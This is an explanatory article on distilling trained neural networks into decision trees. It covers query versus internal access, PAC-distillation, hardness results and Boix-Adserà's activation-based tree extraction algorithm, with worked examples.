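# Using a neural network's internal activations to distil and interpret it

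## What does it mean to distil a network, and how much of it may the algorithm see?

Distilling a trained model means replacing it with a simpler or smaller model that approximates it. The trained model is the source model and its replacement is the target model, though many papers call them teacher and student. The source is usually a neural network, a function built from many simple arithmetic units whose settings are learned from data. The target can be a smaller network, a linear formula, a list of rules or a decision tree.

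*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) gives two reasons why people distil models. The first is that a large network, or an ensemble of several models, takes a lot of computation to run, and a small model with nearly the same outputs takes less. The paper traces this use to a 2006 proposal called "model compression". A 2015 method, which trains a small network to match the large model's raw output scores, made it popular.

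The other reason to distil a network is to understand it. A person can follow a decision tree with a dozen nodes, but can't work out what a network does by reading a million numbers. If such a tree agrees with the network on nearly every input, it shows what the network computes, though not necessarily how. *ELUDE*, one of the methods in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), distils a model's predictions into a linear classifier over labelled concepts. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) proposes using distillation to test theories about the structure inside a trained network. A researcher distils the network into models that have the hypothesised structure built in, then checks whether they reproduce the network's behaviour.

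Most distillation uses only the source network's outputs. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) describes this as mimicking the network's behaviour while treating its internal computations as a black box. But whoever trained the network can also read every intermediate number it computes. The question is when those numbers make it feasible to do a distillation task that would otherwise take too long.

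### A network small enough to write down

Take three input bits, x1, x2 and x3, and the rule "output x2 if x1 is 1, otherwise output x3". The bit x1 works as a switch between the other two. A network with two internal units, A and B, computes this rule exactly:

A = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

B = ReLU(x3 − x1)

output = A + B

Each unit is a neuron, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Here that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. So A is 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, and B is 1 only when x3 is 1 and x1 is 0.

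A neuron's activation is the number it computes on a given input. On the input (1, 1, 0), A has activation 1, B has activation 0, and the output is 1. Neurons at the same depth form a layer. A and B form a hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output. The last hidden layer is called the penultimate layer, and a single linear step turns its activations into the output. A deep network has many hidden layers, but this network has only one, so A and B are also its penultimate layer.

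Ten numbers define the whole network. A and B each have three weights and a bias (some of these are 0), and each has an output weight of 1.

A gradient measures how the output responds to a slight change in an input, weight or bias. The input gradient at (1, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0). Raising x1 or x2 slightly raises both A and the output by the same amount. Changing x3 slightly has no effect, because B's weighted sum is −1 and a small change can't bring it above 0. The weight gradient has ten entries, one per weight or bias. The entries for the two output weights are 1 and 0, the activations of A and B. The entries for A's incoming weights are 1, 1 and 0, the same as the input, and the entry for its bias is 1. B's four entries are all 0 because B is off.

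Algorithms that use such quantities usually collect them into one vector, φ(x), the representation map. Boix-Adserà uses the activations of all internal neurons and mentions the penultimate layer and the weight gradient as alternatives. For the input (1, 1, 0), the first two choices both give (1, 0), and the third gives a vector of ten numbers. Le and Weber (2026) note in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* that the bounds on running time depend on the length of φ(x), so the best choice is the shortest vector that contains the needed information.

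### What the algorithm may receive

A distillation algorithm could have any of five kinds of access to this network.

| Access | What the algorithm receives | On the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelled examples | Inputs drawn at random, each with the network's output | (0, 1, 1) gives 1; (1, 0, 0) gives 0 |
| Queries | The output on any input the algorithm chooses | Try (1, 1, 0), then flip x1 and try (0, 1, 0): 1, then 0 |
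| Activations | The value of every neuron as well | On (1, 1, 0), A = 1 and B = 0 |
| Gradients | The output's response to small changes in inputs or weights | On (1, 1, 0), input gradient (1, 1, 0) |
| All the weights | Every number that defines the network | The ten numbers above |

An algorithm that has the weights can compute everything else in the table. Running the network forwards produces outputs and activations, and applying the chain rule backwards through the layers produces gradients. With queries, an algorithm can produce labelled examples, provided it has random inputs to label. Labelled examples can't replace queries, because with 100 input bits there are about 10^30 possible inputs, and the one the algorithm wants will almost never turn up by chance.

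A layer's activations can be recovered from the weight and bias gradients of the next layer. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved a result of this kind in a study of privacy in federated learning, where users train a shared model by sending in gradients instead of their data. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives every number from the previous layer, dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives exactly the layer's input. In a deep network, that input is the previous layer's activations. For A, this is (1, 1, 0) divided by 1. The bias gradient can't be 0, so the neuron has to be active on the input in question, a condition that *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) spells out for ReLU layers. B doesn't meet this condition here, so it would yield nothing.

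Activations, however, don't always determine the weights. If we replace A with ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 3), both activations stay the same on all eight inputs. The input gradient does distinguish the two versions, since at (1, 1, 0) it changes from (1, 1, 0) to (2, 2, 0).

Queries can replace some access to the internals. If the network accepts fractional inputs and returns unrounded outputs, an algorithm can estimate the input gradient by nudging each input in turn, which takes 101 queries for 100 inputs. Cryptographers have also tried to reconstruct the weights from outputs. Outputs can't fully determine the weights, because doubling A's weights and bias while halving its weight in the output doubles A's activation but leaves every output unchanged. *Normal Alignment* (2026) therefore aims to recover a network only up to such rescaling and the order of neurons within a layer. *Is the Hard-Label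 Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) describes a practical obstacle for attacks that receive only the network's final label. It found neurons that are always active in networks trained on small images, and switching one of them off can take a number of queries exponential in the network's depth. It also presents an algorithm that recovers neurons despite them.

With unlimited time, these differences would matter much less, because an algorithm could query all 10^30 inputs and write down the complete function. So internals can help a distiller mainly by making it faster.

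Papers usually call the levels of access black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define these terms differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses black-box for queries alone, grey-box for a limited view of the internals, such as activations or output probabilities, and white-box for full access, including weights and gradients. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) keeps that scheme. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box means access to logs, prompts and tool traces but no internals. "Query access" for outputs alone and "internal access" for activations, gradients or weights are less ambiguous. Outsiders seldom get internal access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as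 typical of most current third-party evaluations.

### Learning and distilling, side by side

Claims about how fast a network can be distilled need a definition of distillation. Boix-Adserà defines it by changing one part of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard mathematical model of learning from examples, which dates from 1984.

In both settings there is a function f, an unknown probability distribution D over inputs, and an algorithm that must return a function g resembling f. The measure of failure is the probability that the two disagree on a fresh input drawn from D:

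error(g) = P[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

| | PAC-learning | PAC-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | D and f | D |
| Given | n random inputs from D, with f's output on each | n random inputs from D, and f itself |
| f belongs to | the concept class F | the source class F |
| g must belong to | the hypothesis class G | the target class G |
| Requirement | error(g) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ | the same |

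The number ε is the largest share of inputs on which g may disagree with f. The number δ is the largest acceptable probability that a run fails, for instance because the random sample was unrepresentative. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run must have at least a 95% chance of returning a g that disagrees with f on no more than 1% of inputs. The guarantee has to hold for every f in F and every distribution D, within a stated number of samples and running time.

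The running example is a larger version of the switch rule. The input now has 100 bits, and the rule still outputs x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 otherwise. The other 97 bits don't affect the output. A network has learned this rule, and the goal is to distil the network into a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in answers. The correct tree tests x1 at the root, then x2 on one branch and x3 on the other. It has seven nodes, four of which are leaves.

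Suppose every bit is an independent coin toss, and an algorithm returns a tree that ignores x1 and always outputs x2. This tree is wrong when x1 is 0 and x2 differs from x3, so its error is 1/4. If D instead sets x1 to 1 in 99 inputs out of 100, the same tree has an error of 0.005 and passes at ε = 0.01. Under coin tosses, x2 and x3 each agree with the output three times in four, but x1 agrees with it exactly half the time, as does each of the 97 idle bits, so checking one bit at a time will not show that x1 is the switch.

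The error formula compares g with the network, not with the correct answers, so a tree that matches the network exactly, including its mistakes, has error 0.

Distilling a network is never harder than learning, apart from the n extra runs of the network needed to label the sample inputs. If an algorithm can learn functions in F using hypotheses from G, a distiller can pass it these labelled inputs and return its output, with the same ε and δ. The definition is interesting because distilling may be much easier than learning. Boix-Adserà's main example is an algorithm that extracts decision trees by reading activations.

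If F and G are the same class, distillation is trivial because the algorithm can return f unchanged, with error 0 and no samples. Compression is not trivial because the source model exceeds the target class's size limit, and extracting a tree is not trivial because a table of weights is not a tree. In the running example, the weights determine the answer on every input, but the algorithm still has the computational problem of finding the seven-node tree that matches them. It also has a statistical problem because D is unknown, so it must rely on its sample to learn which disagreements matter.

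By this definition, the distiller receives the whole source model, which for a network means all the weights, but an algorithm may use less. Boix-Adserà's method for functions that depend on only a few input bits only runs the network on chosen inputs, while the decision-tree method also reads φ(x).

Many networks do not compute any small tree. For these, Boix-Adserà defines agnostic distillation, in which g's error must be within ε of the lowest error that any member of G achieves. A 2011 framework had already covered the case where f may be any labelling function. The newer definition lets F be a restricted class, such as networks with a particular internal structure, which allows the theory to include assumptions about activations.

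### The 1995 division of rule extraction

Researchers were choosing between examining a network's internals and only querying it long before the term PAC-distillation was used. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) used five criteria to classify the methods then available for turning trained networks into logical rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes these criteria in a review of 89 papers going back to 1988. One criterion, "translucency", is how much of the network's internals a method uses. Decompositional methods extract a rule for each neuron and then chain the rules together. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and describe its output directly in terms of its input.

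Duch's *Understanding the data* describes SUBSET, a decompositional method from 1993 that goes through the subsets of a neuron's incoming weights and keeps those whose sum exceeds the neuron's threshold. Neuron A in the small network has a bias of −1, so its threshold is 1. The weights on x1 and x2 are each 1, so neither exceeds the threshold alone, but their sum does, which gives the rule "A if x1 and x2". Neuron B gives the rule "B if x3 and not x1", and joining the two rules recovers the original switch.

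This is quick with three inputs, but the number of subsets doubles with every further input. At 100 inputs there are about 10^30 subsets for each neuron, so users of the method had to limit the search with heuristics. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that decompositional methods assume activations take discrete values after training. A and B do take discrete values on bit inputs because their weights were picked by hand, but a ReLU neuron can in general take any value from 0 upwards.

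The best-known early pedagogical method is TREPAN. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) uses it to grow a decision tree that approximates a given network, querying the network for labels as needed. According to Duch, TREPAN considers more than 1,000 cases before choosing the test for a node. Craven and Shavlik judged the trees partly by their fidelity, the share of inputs on which tree and network agree. On inputs drawn from D, expected fidelity is 1 minus the error in the PAC-distillation formula.

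The scheme had a third class, "eclectic", for methods that examine the neurons but produce rules that map inputs directly to outputs. Alsowail (2026) still sorts rule extraction into three such categories. Boix-Adserà's decision-tree algorithm would count as eclectic, since it reads activations and returns a tree that tests only input bits.

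## How far can an algorithm get with queries alone?

Queries are enough to distil a network quickly if its output depends on only a few input bits. A function that depends on at most k of its d input bits is called a k-junta. The running example, which outputs x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 otherwise, is a 3-junta on 100 bits. To distil it, an algorithm has to find the three relevant bits and then the rule that determines the output from them.

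### Finding the relevant bits

Binary search starts from two inputs with different outputs. In the example, the all-zeros input gives 0 and the all-ones input gives 1. The algorithm then queries an input with 0 in the first 50 positions and 1 in the last 50, and gets 0. This input differs from the all-ones input only in the first 50 bits, yet gives a different output, so at least one of those bits is relevant. Next it tries 0 in the first 25 positions and 1 everywhere else. The output is 0 again, so at least one of those 25 bits is relevant. Each query roughly halves the candidates, and after seven queries only x3 is left.

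To find another relevant bit, the algorithm needs two inputs that agree on x3 but have different outputs. Random queries soon find such a pair because, for example, the output is 0 for a quarter of the inputs where x3 is 1. A second binary search, over the bits where the two inputs differ, finds x1 or x2, and a third search finds the other. The algorithm then queries all eight combinations of the three bits to fill in a truth table. The searches take about 21 queries, the table takes 8, and finding the starting pairs takes some random queries.

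No method could do much better. Each query returns one bit of information, and about 35 million functions depend on exactly three of 100 bits, so an algorithm needs at least 26 queries to be sure of telling them apart. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Costa, 2017) gives an algorithm that uses on the order of k log d + 2^k log(1/δ) queries for a small failure probability δ, and proves that every randomised algorithm needs at least on the order of k log d + 2^k queries.

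Boix-Adserà turns this into a result about distillation by running the network once for each query. If one run takes time T, the algorithm distils any network that computes a k-junta in time

O(T · k log d + T · 2^k log(1/δ)) + poly(2^k, d)

where poly means some polynomial in the quantities listed. The error ε is 0, so the extracted junta matches the network on every input. The algorithm therefore needs no samples from the distribution D, and the network's architecture doesn't matter.

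Learning the same junta from random examples appears to be much harder. Checking one bit at a time can miss the switch x1, so a learner could instead test every set of three bits. There are 161,700 of these, and for sets of k bits the number grows roughly as d^k. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) lists a faster algorithm by Valiant that handles noisy labels in about d^(0.8k) time. Boix-Adserà cites a conjecture that learning from noisy examples takes at least on the order of d^k operations, which is therefore too strong in that exact form. But the exponent in Valiant's bound still grows in proportion to k, and according to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), the same is true of the fastest known algorithms even without noise. With d = 100 and k = 10, Valiant's bound is about 10^16 operations, while the query method needs several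 thousand queries.

Boix-Adserà takes this as support for a "learn first, distill later" approach, in which training uses most of the computation and extraction is cheap.

### Why decision trees are harder

A decision tree's size s is its number of leaves, and its depth r is the largest number of tests on any path from root to leaf. The tree for the running example has s = 4 and r = 2.

Any k-junta can be written as a tree with 2^k leaves, but a small tree can depend on many bits. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, but it can contain 31 tests, each of a different bit. It is then a 31-junta, and its truth table has about 2.1 billion rows. Binary search would still find each relevant bit in about seven queries, but filling in the table would take far too long.

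An algorithm can identify a tree without the whole table. *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021) shows that about s log d queries and a modest number of random examples are enough to learn a tree of size s when every bit is an independent coin toss. However, the running time is (s/ε)^O(log s), which grows faster than any polynomial in s, because finding a small tree that fits the answers takes so long.

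This difficulty comes largely from requiring the answer to be a tree. In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) list polynomial-time query algorithms that learn functions computed by small trees but return other kinds of formula, such as polynomials. Those formulas predict the output well, but a person can't follow them as easily as a tree.

### The fastest algorithms

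The classic algorithm for learning trees, which Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published in 1989, uses only random examples and works for any distribution. It takes d^O(log s) time and can return a tree with d^O(log s) leaves, even when a tree with s leaves exists. With d = 100 and s = 32, and ignoring the constant hidden by the O, the bound is 100^5, or 10 billion leaves, which would make the tree useless as an explanation. The known way to guarantee a tree of size s under any distribution is a dynamic program that takes 2^O(d) time.

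Queries help a lot when inputs are uniform, meaning that every bit is an independent coin toss. Algorithms for this case rank bits by influence, which is the probability that replacing the bit with a fresh coin toss changes the output. An algorithm can estimate influence by querying random inputs before and after the replacement. A simple greedy method puts the most influential bit at the root, then does the same within each branch. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) proved that this method learns a tree of size s in time polynomial in d and s^(log(s/ε) · log(1/ε)).

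The running example shows how the greedy method can build a larger tree than necessary. When the inputs are coin tosses, x1, x2 and x3 all have influence 1/4, so the method might start with x2. Both branches then still depend on x1 and x3, and the finished tree has six leaves instead of four. For some larger functions that a tree of size s can compute, the greedy method has to grow a tree with roughly s^(log s) leaves before it achieves any useful accuracy.

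Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, avoid this by trying several influential bits at each node and keeping the best result. They show that a short list of candidates is enough:

1. The influences of all the bits in a tree of size s add up to at most log s. So at most (log s)/τ bits can have influence τ or more.
2. Any tree of size s can lose all its tests of bits whose influence at that point is below τ, and the pruned tree disagrees with the original on at most a fraction τ log s of inputs.
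3. With τ = ε/log s, this disagreement is at most ε, and the algorithm has at most (log s)²/ε candidates to try at each node.

The algorithm can also ignore nodes deeper than about log(s/ε), because too few inputs reach them to matter. For a fixed ε, the running time is poly(d) · s^O(log log s). This is described as almost polynomial because log log s grows very slowly. If s is a million, log s is about 20 but log log s is only about 4.3. The algorithm returns a tree of size s. It also works when the source function is only close to a small tree, as a trained network's function might be.

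Before this result, the fastest algorithms for uniform inputs took d^Ω(log d) time on trees of polynomial size. According to Blanc and colleagues, this was true even of algorithms that received an explicit description of the function. So full access to a network's weights had not by itself led to a faster algorithm.

### What is proven to be hard

Koch and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary distributions, finding a tree of size s is NP-hard even with queries. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

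Their proof starts from a graph, a set of points called vertices with edges joining some pairs. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. Koch and colleagues define a function with one input bit per vertex. It outputs 1 only when exactly two bits are 1 and an edge joins those two vertices. Queries about this function are easy to answer by checking the graph. But in a padded version of the function, the size of the smallest tree depends on the size of the smallest vertex cover. An algorithm that quickly found the smallest tree would therefore quickly solve the vertex cover problem too.

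This argument depends on the choice of distribution. If the input bits were coin tosses, exactly two of them would almost never be 1 in a large graph, so a tree with a single leaf marked 0 would be nearly perfect. The proof therefore uses a distribution concentrated on a small set of inputs that force any accurate tree to be large.

The problem stays NP-hard even if the algorithm has complete descriptions of the function and the distribution. Reading a network's weights therefore can't remove this hardness for every network. A faster method has to assume something about the network, as Boix-Adserà's activation-based algorithm does.

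Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) extended the result in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, showing that the problem remains NP-hard even if the algorithm may return a tree that is any constant multiple of the optimal size. They first proved hardness for a small gap between the optimal and permitted sizes, then widened the gap by combining r independent copies of the function with XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of the copies do. This raises the ratio between the two sizes to the power r, so 15 copies turn a 5% gap into a factor of about 2.

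| Access and inputs | Fastest known time | Size of tree returned | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples, any distribution | d^O(log s) | Up to d^O(log s) | NP-hard to find size s |
| Queries, uniform inputs | poly(d) · s^O(log log s), for fixed ε | s | Polynomial time is an open problem |
| Queries, any distribution | d^O(log s) | Up to d^O(log s) | NP-hard to get within any constant factor of s |
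| Queries, any distribution, exact size | 2^O(d) | s | NP-hard |

The third row has a wide gap between the barrier and the best algorithm, which is still the one from 1989 and makes no use of queries. The 2024 paper describes it as reasonable to conjecture that no query algorithm can beat the 1989 one, but doesn't prove this. Its result leaves open whether a polynomial-time query algorithm could return a tree with, say, s² leaves.

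For uniform inputs, *Open Problem* (2022) poses the problem of finding a query algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d, s and 1/ε. There is little sign that anyone has found one since. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still relies on the bound from Blanc and colleagues. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) covers a related class, ORs of k clauses.

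*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent advance, covers more distributions instead of improving the speed. It analyses the greedy method when the bits are independent but each may have its own probability of being 1. If a balanced tree of size s computes the function, the greedy tree has at most s^O(log s · log(e/ε)) leaves, where e is about 2.718. This guarantee is weaker than the one Blanc and colleagues give for uniform inputs, but the method is closer to the tree-building programs people use and doesn't require knowing s in advance.

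### Extracting trees in practice

Practical methods usually build a reasonably good tree greedily instead of searching for the smallest one. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's method from 1995, uses queries to make up for the shortage of data deep in the tree. If a tree splits 1,000 training examples evenly, only about 31 reach each node at depth 5, too few to choose the next test reliably. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to a node, then queries the network for their labels.

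TREPAN doesn't guarantee how closely its tree matches the network. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) adds such a guarantee with TREPAC, a method that draws random inputs, queries the model for labels and greedily builds a tree from them. A formula gives the sample size needed so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any tree that fits the sample well enough has error below ε on fresh inputs. The guarantee applies only if the greedy search finds such a tree, and it doesn't ensure that the tree is as small as possible.

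They tested TREPAC on two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, language models trained to fill in a missing word. Each test sentence left out the pronoun and described a person by birth period, place and occupation, such as a singer born in Africa after 1970. The output was whether the model preferred "she" or "he". Five periods, nine places and eight occupations gave 360 possible sentences, described by 22 input bits.

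The trees showed that occupation affected the choice of pronoun most. The most common rule was that a nurse is female, followed by rules that an industrialist, a footballer and a boxer are male. An earlier study of the same models, which used a different query algorithm, had also found occupational gender bias. Labelling a training set took about 85 to 510 seconds, and building the trees took negligible time.

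The guarantee was loose. Ozaki and colleagues set ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, so a tree could meet it and still disagree with the model on up to a fifth of the sentences. Their formula required between 124 and 546 sampled sentences, depending on the size of the tree and the number of mistakes allowed on the sample. In six of the 16 settings, this was more than the 360 possible sentences, so querying every sentence once would have taken fewer queries and shown the model's exact behaviour. Exhaustive querying is possible here because the template limits the language model to 360 inputs. With 100 free bits it would be impossible, and TREPAC's greedy search would have no guarantee of finding a small tree that fits.

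## How do activations make it feasible to extract a decision tree?

Finding small decision trees is NP-hard, so Boix-Adserà assumes that the activations encode the tree's intermediate steps as weighted sums. An algorithm can then look for those steps one at a time instead of searching through whole trees.

### The linear representation property

Let the representation map φ(x), usually the activations of all the neurons, have m entries. Let G be a set of functions of the input, called features. The network has the linear representation property for G, with bound τ, if every feature g in G has a vector of weights w such that

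w·φ(x) = g(x) for all x, and ‖w‖ ≤ τ

Here w·φ(x) is the weighted sum of the activations, and the same weights w must work for every input. The norm ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of w. Limiting the norm rules out cases where a feature is so weakly present in the activations that only huge weights could recover it.

For a decision tree, the features are the clauses along every path from the root. A clause is an AND of literals, and a literal is an input bit or its negation. Since a path may stop at any node, each node has its own clause, which is true for exactly the inputs that reach the node. The tree for the running example has seven nodes and therefore seven clauses:

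- the empty clause, which is true for every input
- "x1" and "not x1"
- "x1 and x2" and "x1 and not x2"
- "not x1 and x3" and "not x1 and not x3"

A network can compute a tree exactly and still lack this property. The two-neuron network for the switch rule has A = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and B = ReLU(x3 − x1), and its output is A + B. Both activations are 0 on the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Every weighted sum of A and B is therefore the same for both inputs, but x1 is not, so the network doesn't represent the clause "x1".

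Two more neurons fix this:

C = ReLU(x1 − x2)

D = ReLU(1 − x1 − x3)

C computes "x1 and not x2" and D computes "not x1 and not x3". Exactly one of the four neurons is now active on any binary input, with activation 1. The clause "x1" equals A + C, "not x1" equals B + D, and the empty clause equals A + B + C + D. The last sum has four weights of 1, so its weight vector has norm 2 and the property holds with τ = 2.

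C and D have weight 0 in the output, so the network still gives the same answer on every input. The property therefore depends on how the network computes its function, and queries can't show whether a network has it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Boix-Adserà's Theorem 3.6 applies to any network that computes some tree of size s and depth r on d input bits and has the property for that tree's clauses. Let B be an upper bound on the norm of φ(x). If the inputs are uniform, the algorithm returns a tree of size s that has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, in time

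poly(d, m, 1/ε, s, log(1/δ), τ, B)

For other distributions, the running time is polynomial in these quantities and in 2^r. The number of samples is polynomial in 1/ε, s, log(d/δ) and log(τB), so adding more input bits hardly increases it. The algorithm doesn't use the network's weights, and these bounds count one run of the network, including reading its activations, as a single step.

Boix-Adserà describes this as the first polynomial-time algorithm for distilling neural networks into decision trees. The algorithm first finds a list of clauses that includes every path of the tree, then assembles the best tree from the list.

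### Phase 1: finding the clauses

The algorithm tests each clause with a linear probe, which is a linear function of the activations φ(x). It draws random inputs, records the activations for each one and computes from the input bits whether the clause is true. Among weights with norm at most τ, it then finds those that predict the clause's truth value from the activations with the smallest average squared error. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard methods solve it quickly.

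The search builds up clauses one literal at a time:

1. Start with the empty clause.
2. Probe every clause on the current list and discard those that fail.
3. Extend each survivor by one literal in every possible way, which gives the next list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clauses reach the chosen maximum depth R.

This search finds every path of the tree unless a probe gives a wrong result, which is unlikely with enough samples. The property ensures that the activations also represent the clauses of the shorter paths that each path starts with. Each shorter clause therefore passes its probe, and the next step extends it by every possible literal, including the next one on the path.

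A clause with i literals passes if its best squared error is at most 2^(−i−3) and fails if that error is at least 2^(−i−2). Between these thresholds, the probe may give either result. The thresholds shrink with i because longer clauses are true less often. A clause with five literals is true for 1 in 32 uniformly random inputs, so a probe that always predicted 0 would have a squared error of 1/32.

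In the running example with 100 bits, let φ(x) consist of the four activations A, B, C and D. The empty clause passes, and the algorithm extends it to 200 clauses with one literal each. At this level the passing threshold is 1/16 and the failing threshold is 1/8.

| Clause | Best prediction from the activations | Squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | A + C | 0 | Pass |
| not x1 | B + D | 0 | Pass |
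| x2 | A + (B + D)/2 | 1/8 | Fail |
| x3 | B + (A + C)/2 | 1/8 | Fail |
| Any of the 97 idle bits | (A + B + C + D)/2 | 1/4 | Fail |

The negations of x2, x3 and the idle bits have the same errors as the bits themselves. For x2, the activations give the exact value when x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, they contain no information about x2, so the best prediction is 1/2, which has a squared error of 1/4. x1 is 0 half the time, so the average error is 1/8. For an idle bit, the best prediction is always 1/2.

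Only "x1" and "not x1" remain, so the activations immediately reveal the switch, which a learner would miss if it compared each bit separately with the output.

Each of the two surviving clauses can take any of 198 further literals, which gives 396 clauses with two literals. The maximum depth here is 2, so the algorithm passes these to phase 2 without probing them. The full list has 1 + 200 + 396 = 597 of the 20,001 possible clauses with up to two literals, and the algorithm has run 201 probes.

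### Why the list of clauses stays short

If too many false clauses passed the probe, the list could grow by a factor of up to 200 at every level. Boix-Adserà's Lemma 3.8 prevents this by limiting how many clauses the activations can represent. Suppose weights of norm at most τ can predict each of n clauses, all with k literals, to within a small squared error. Then

n ≤ 2^(3k+4) · τ² · E‖φ(x)‖²

where E‖φ(x)‖² is the average squared norm of the activations over uniform inputs. The number of input bits d doesn't appear in this limit, although the number of possible clauses grows roughly as d^k. In the running example, τ is 2 and ‖φ(x)‖ is always 1, so the limit for k = 2 is 4,096 clauses out of a possible 19,800. It is a loose limit, since the four activations represent only four two-literal clauses exactly.

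The proof uses Fourier analysis on bits. Write each bit as y = 2x − 1, so that its value is 1 or −1. The clause "x1 and x2" then becomes

(1 + y1)(1 + y2)/4 = (1 + y1 + y2 + y1·y2)/4

In the same way, any clause with k literals becomes a sum of 2^k products of bits, each with a coefficient of 1/2^k or −1/2^k. Under uniform inputs, products of different sets of bits are uncorrelated. Exactly one product in the sum contains all k bits, so if two clauses of the same length use different sets of bits, each has a product that the other lacks. For example, "x1 and x2" contains y1·y2, and "x1 and x3" contains y1·y3.

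The activations have to contain all of these terms. Weights of norm τ can magnify φ(x) by at most a factor of τ, so φ(x) must contain each full product with a strength of at least 1/(2^k · τ). Because the products are uncorrelated, their squared strengths add up, and the total can't exceed E‖φ(x)‖². There can therefore be at most 4^k · τ² · E‖φ(x)‖² clauses on different sets of bits. Up to 2^k clauses can share the same bits with different negations, which raises the first factor to 2^(3k). The remaining factor of 16 allows for approximation error. Boix-Adserà's proof makes the same comparison using determinants, which measure the volume that the clauses span.

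The published lemma allows a squared error of up to 2^(−k−2), but its proof covers only errors up to 2^(−2k−4). A counterexample shows that the published limit is too high. In it, φ(x) contains only the constant 1 and the 100 input bits, written as y1, …, y100 with values 1 or −1. The prediction (1 + y1 + y2)/4 for "x1 and x2" leaves out only the term y1·y2/4, so its squared error is 1/16, which is the published limit for k = 2. The same kind of prediction works for all 19,800 two-literal clauses. Its weights have a squared norm of 3/16 and φ(x) has a squared norm of 101, so the lemma's formula would allow at most 1,024 · 3/16 · 101 = 19,392 clauses, fewer than the 19,800 that can be predicted.

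Stricter probes fix the argument: if the pass and fail thresholds for clauses with i literals are 2^(−2i−5) and 2^(−2i−4), the proof covers every clause that passes. Each probe needs more samples, but its running time is still polynomial in 2^i, so the theorem's running time remains polynomial in the same quantities. In the running example, the first-level thresholds become 1/128 and 1/64, and the same two clauses pass.

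### Phase 2: assembling the tree

The second phase gives each clause S on the list a value:

v(S) = P[S is true and f(x) = 1] − P[S is true and f(x) = 0]

Here f is the network's output and the probabilities are over the distribution D. The best answer for a leaf at S is 1 when v(S) is positive and 0 when it is negative, and the leaf then contributes |v(S)| to the tree's total. The total over all the leaves equals 2 · P[tree agrees with network] − 1, so the tree with the highest total is also the most accurate.

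The algorithm finds this tree by dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and reuses their answers. Let best(S, t) be the highest total for a subtree that starts at S and has t leaves. For one leaf, this is |v(S)|. For more leaves, the algorithm tries every bit xj for which both extensions of S are on the list, along with every way to divide t into a + b:

best(S, t) = max over j, a and b of [best(S and xj, a) + best(S and not xj, b)]

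The algorithm works backwards from the longest clauses to the empty clause, where the answer describes a whole tree. This takes time polynomial in d, s and the length of the list.

For the running example with uniform inputs, the values are:

| Clause | v(S) |
|---|---|
| x1 and x2; not x1 and x3 | 1/4 |
| x1 and not x2; not x1 and not x3 | −1/4 |
| x2; x3 | 1/4 |
| not x2; not x3 | −1/4 |
| All other clauses on the list | 0 |

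The clause "x1 and x2" is true for a quarter of inputs, and the output is always 1 on them, so its value is 1/4. The clause "x1 and x3" is also true for a quarter of inputs, but the output there is x2, which is 1 half the time, so the probabilities of outputs 1 and 0 cancel out and the clause's value is 0.

The correct tree has four leaves worth 1/4 each, for a total of 1, which means it agrees with the network on every input. A tree that always outputs x2 has a total of 1/2, or 75% agreement. The order of literals in a clause doesn't matter, so the list also contains the clauses for a tree that tests x2 first and then x1, but this tree's total is also only 1/2. Given four leaves, the algorithm therefore puts x1 at the root, even though the clauses "x1" and "not x1" both have value 0.

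In practice, the algorithm estimates each value from random samples. If every estimate is within ε/s of the truth, the total for a tree with s leaves is off by at most ε. The chosen tree's true total is then at least 1 − 2ε, so its error is at most ε.

### Depth and unfamiliar inputs

The maximum depth R determines how much computation phase 1 needs, because the limit in Lemma 3.8 grows as 2^(3k). With uniform inputs, the search can stop at depth log(s/ε), since too few inputs reach deeper nodes to matter. At this depth 2^R is about s/ε, so the computation is polynomial in s and 1/ε.

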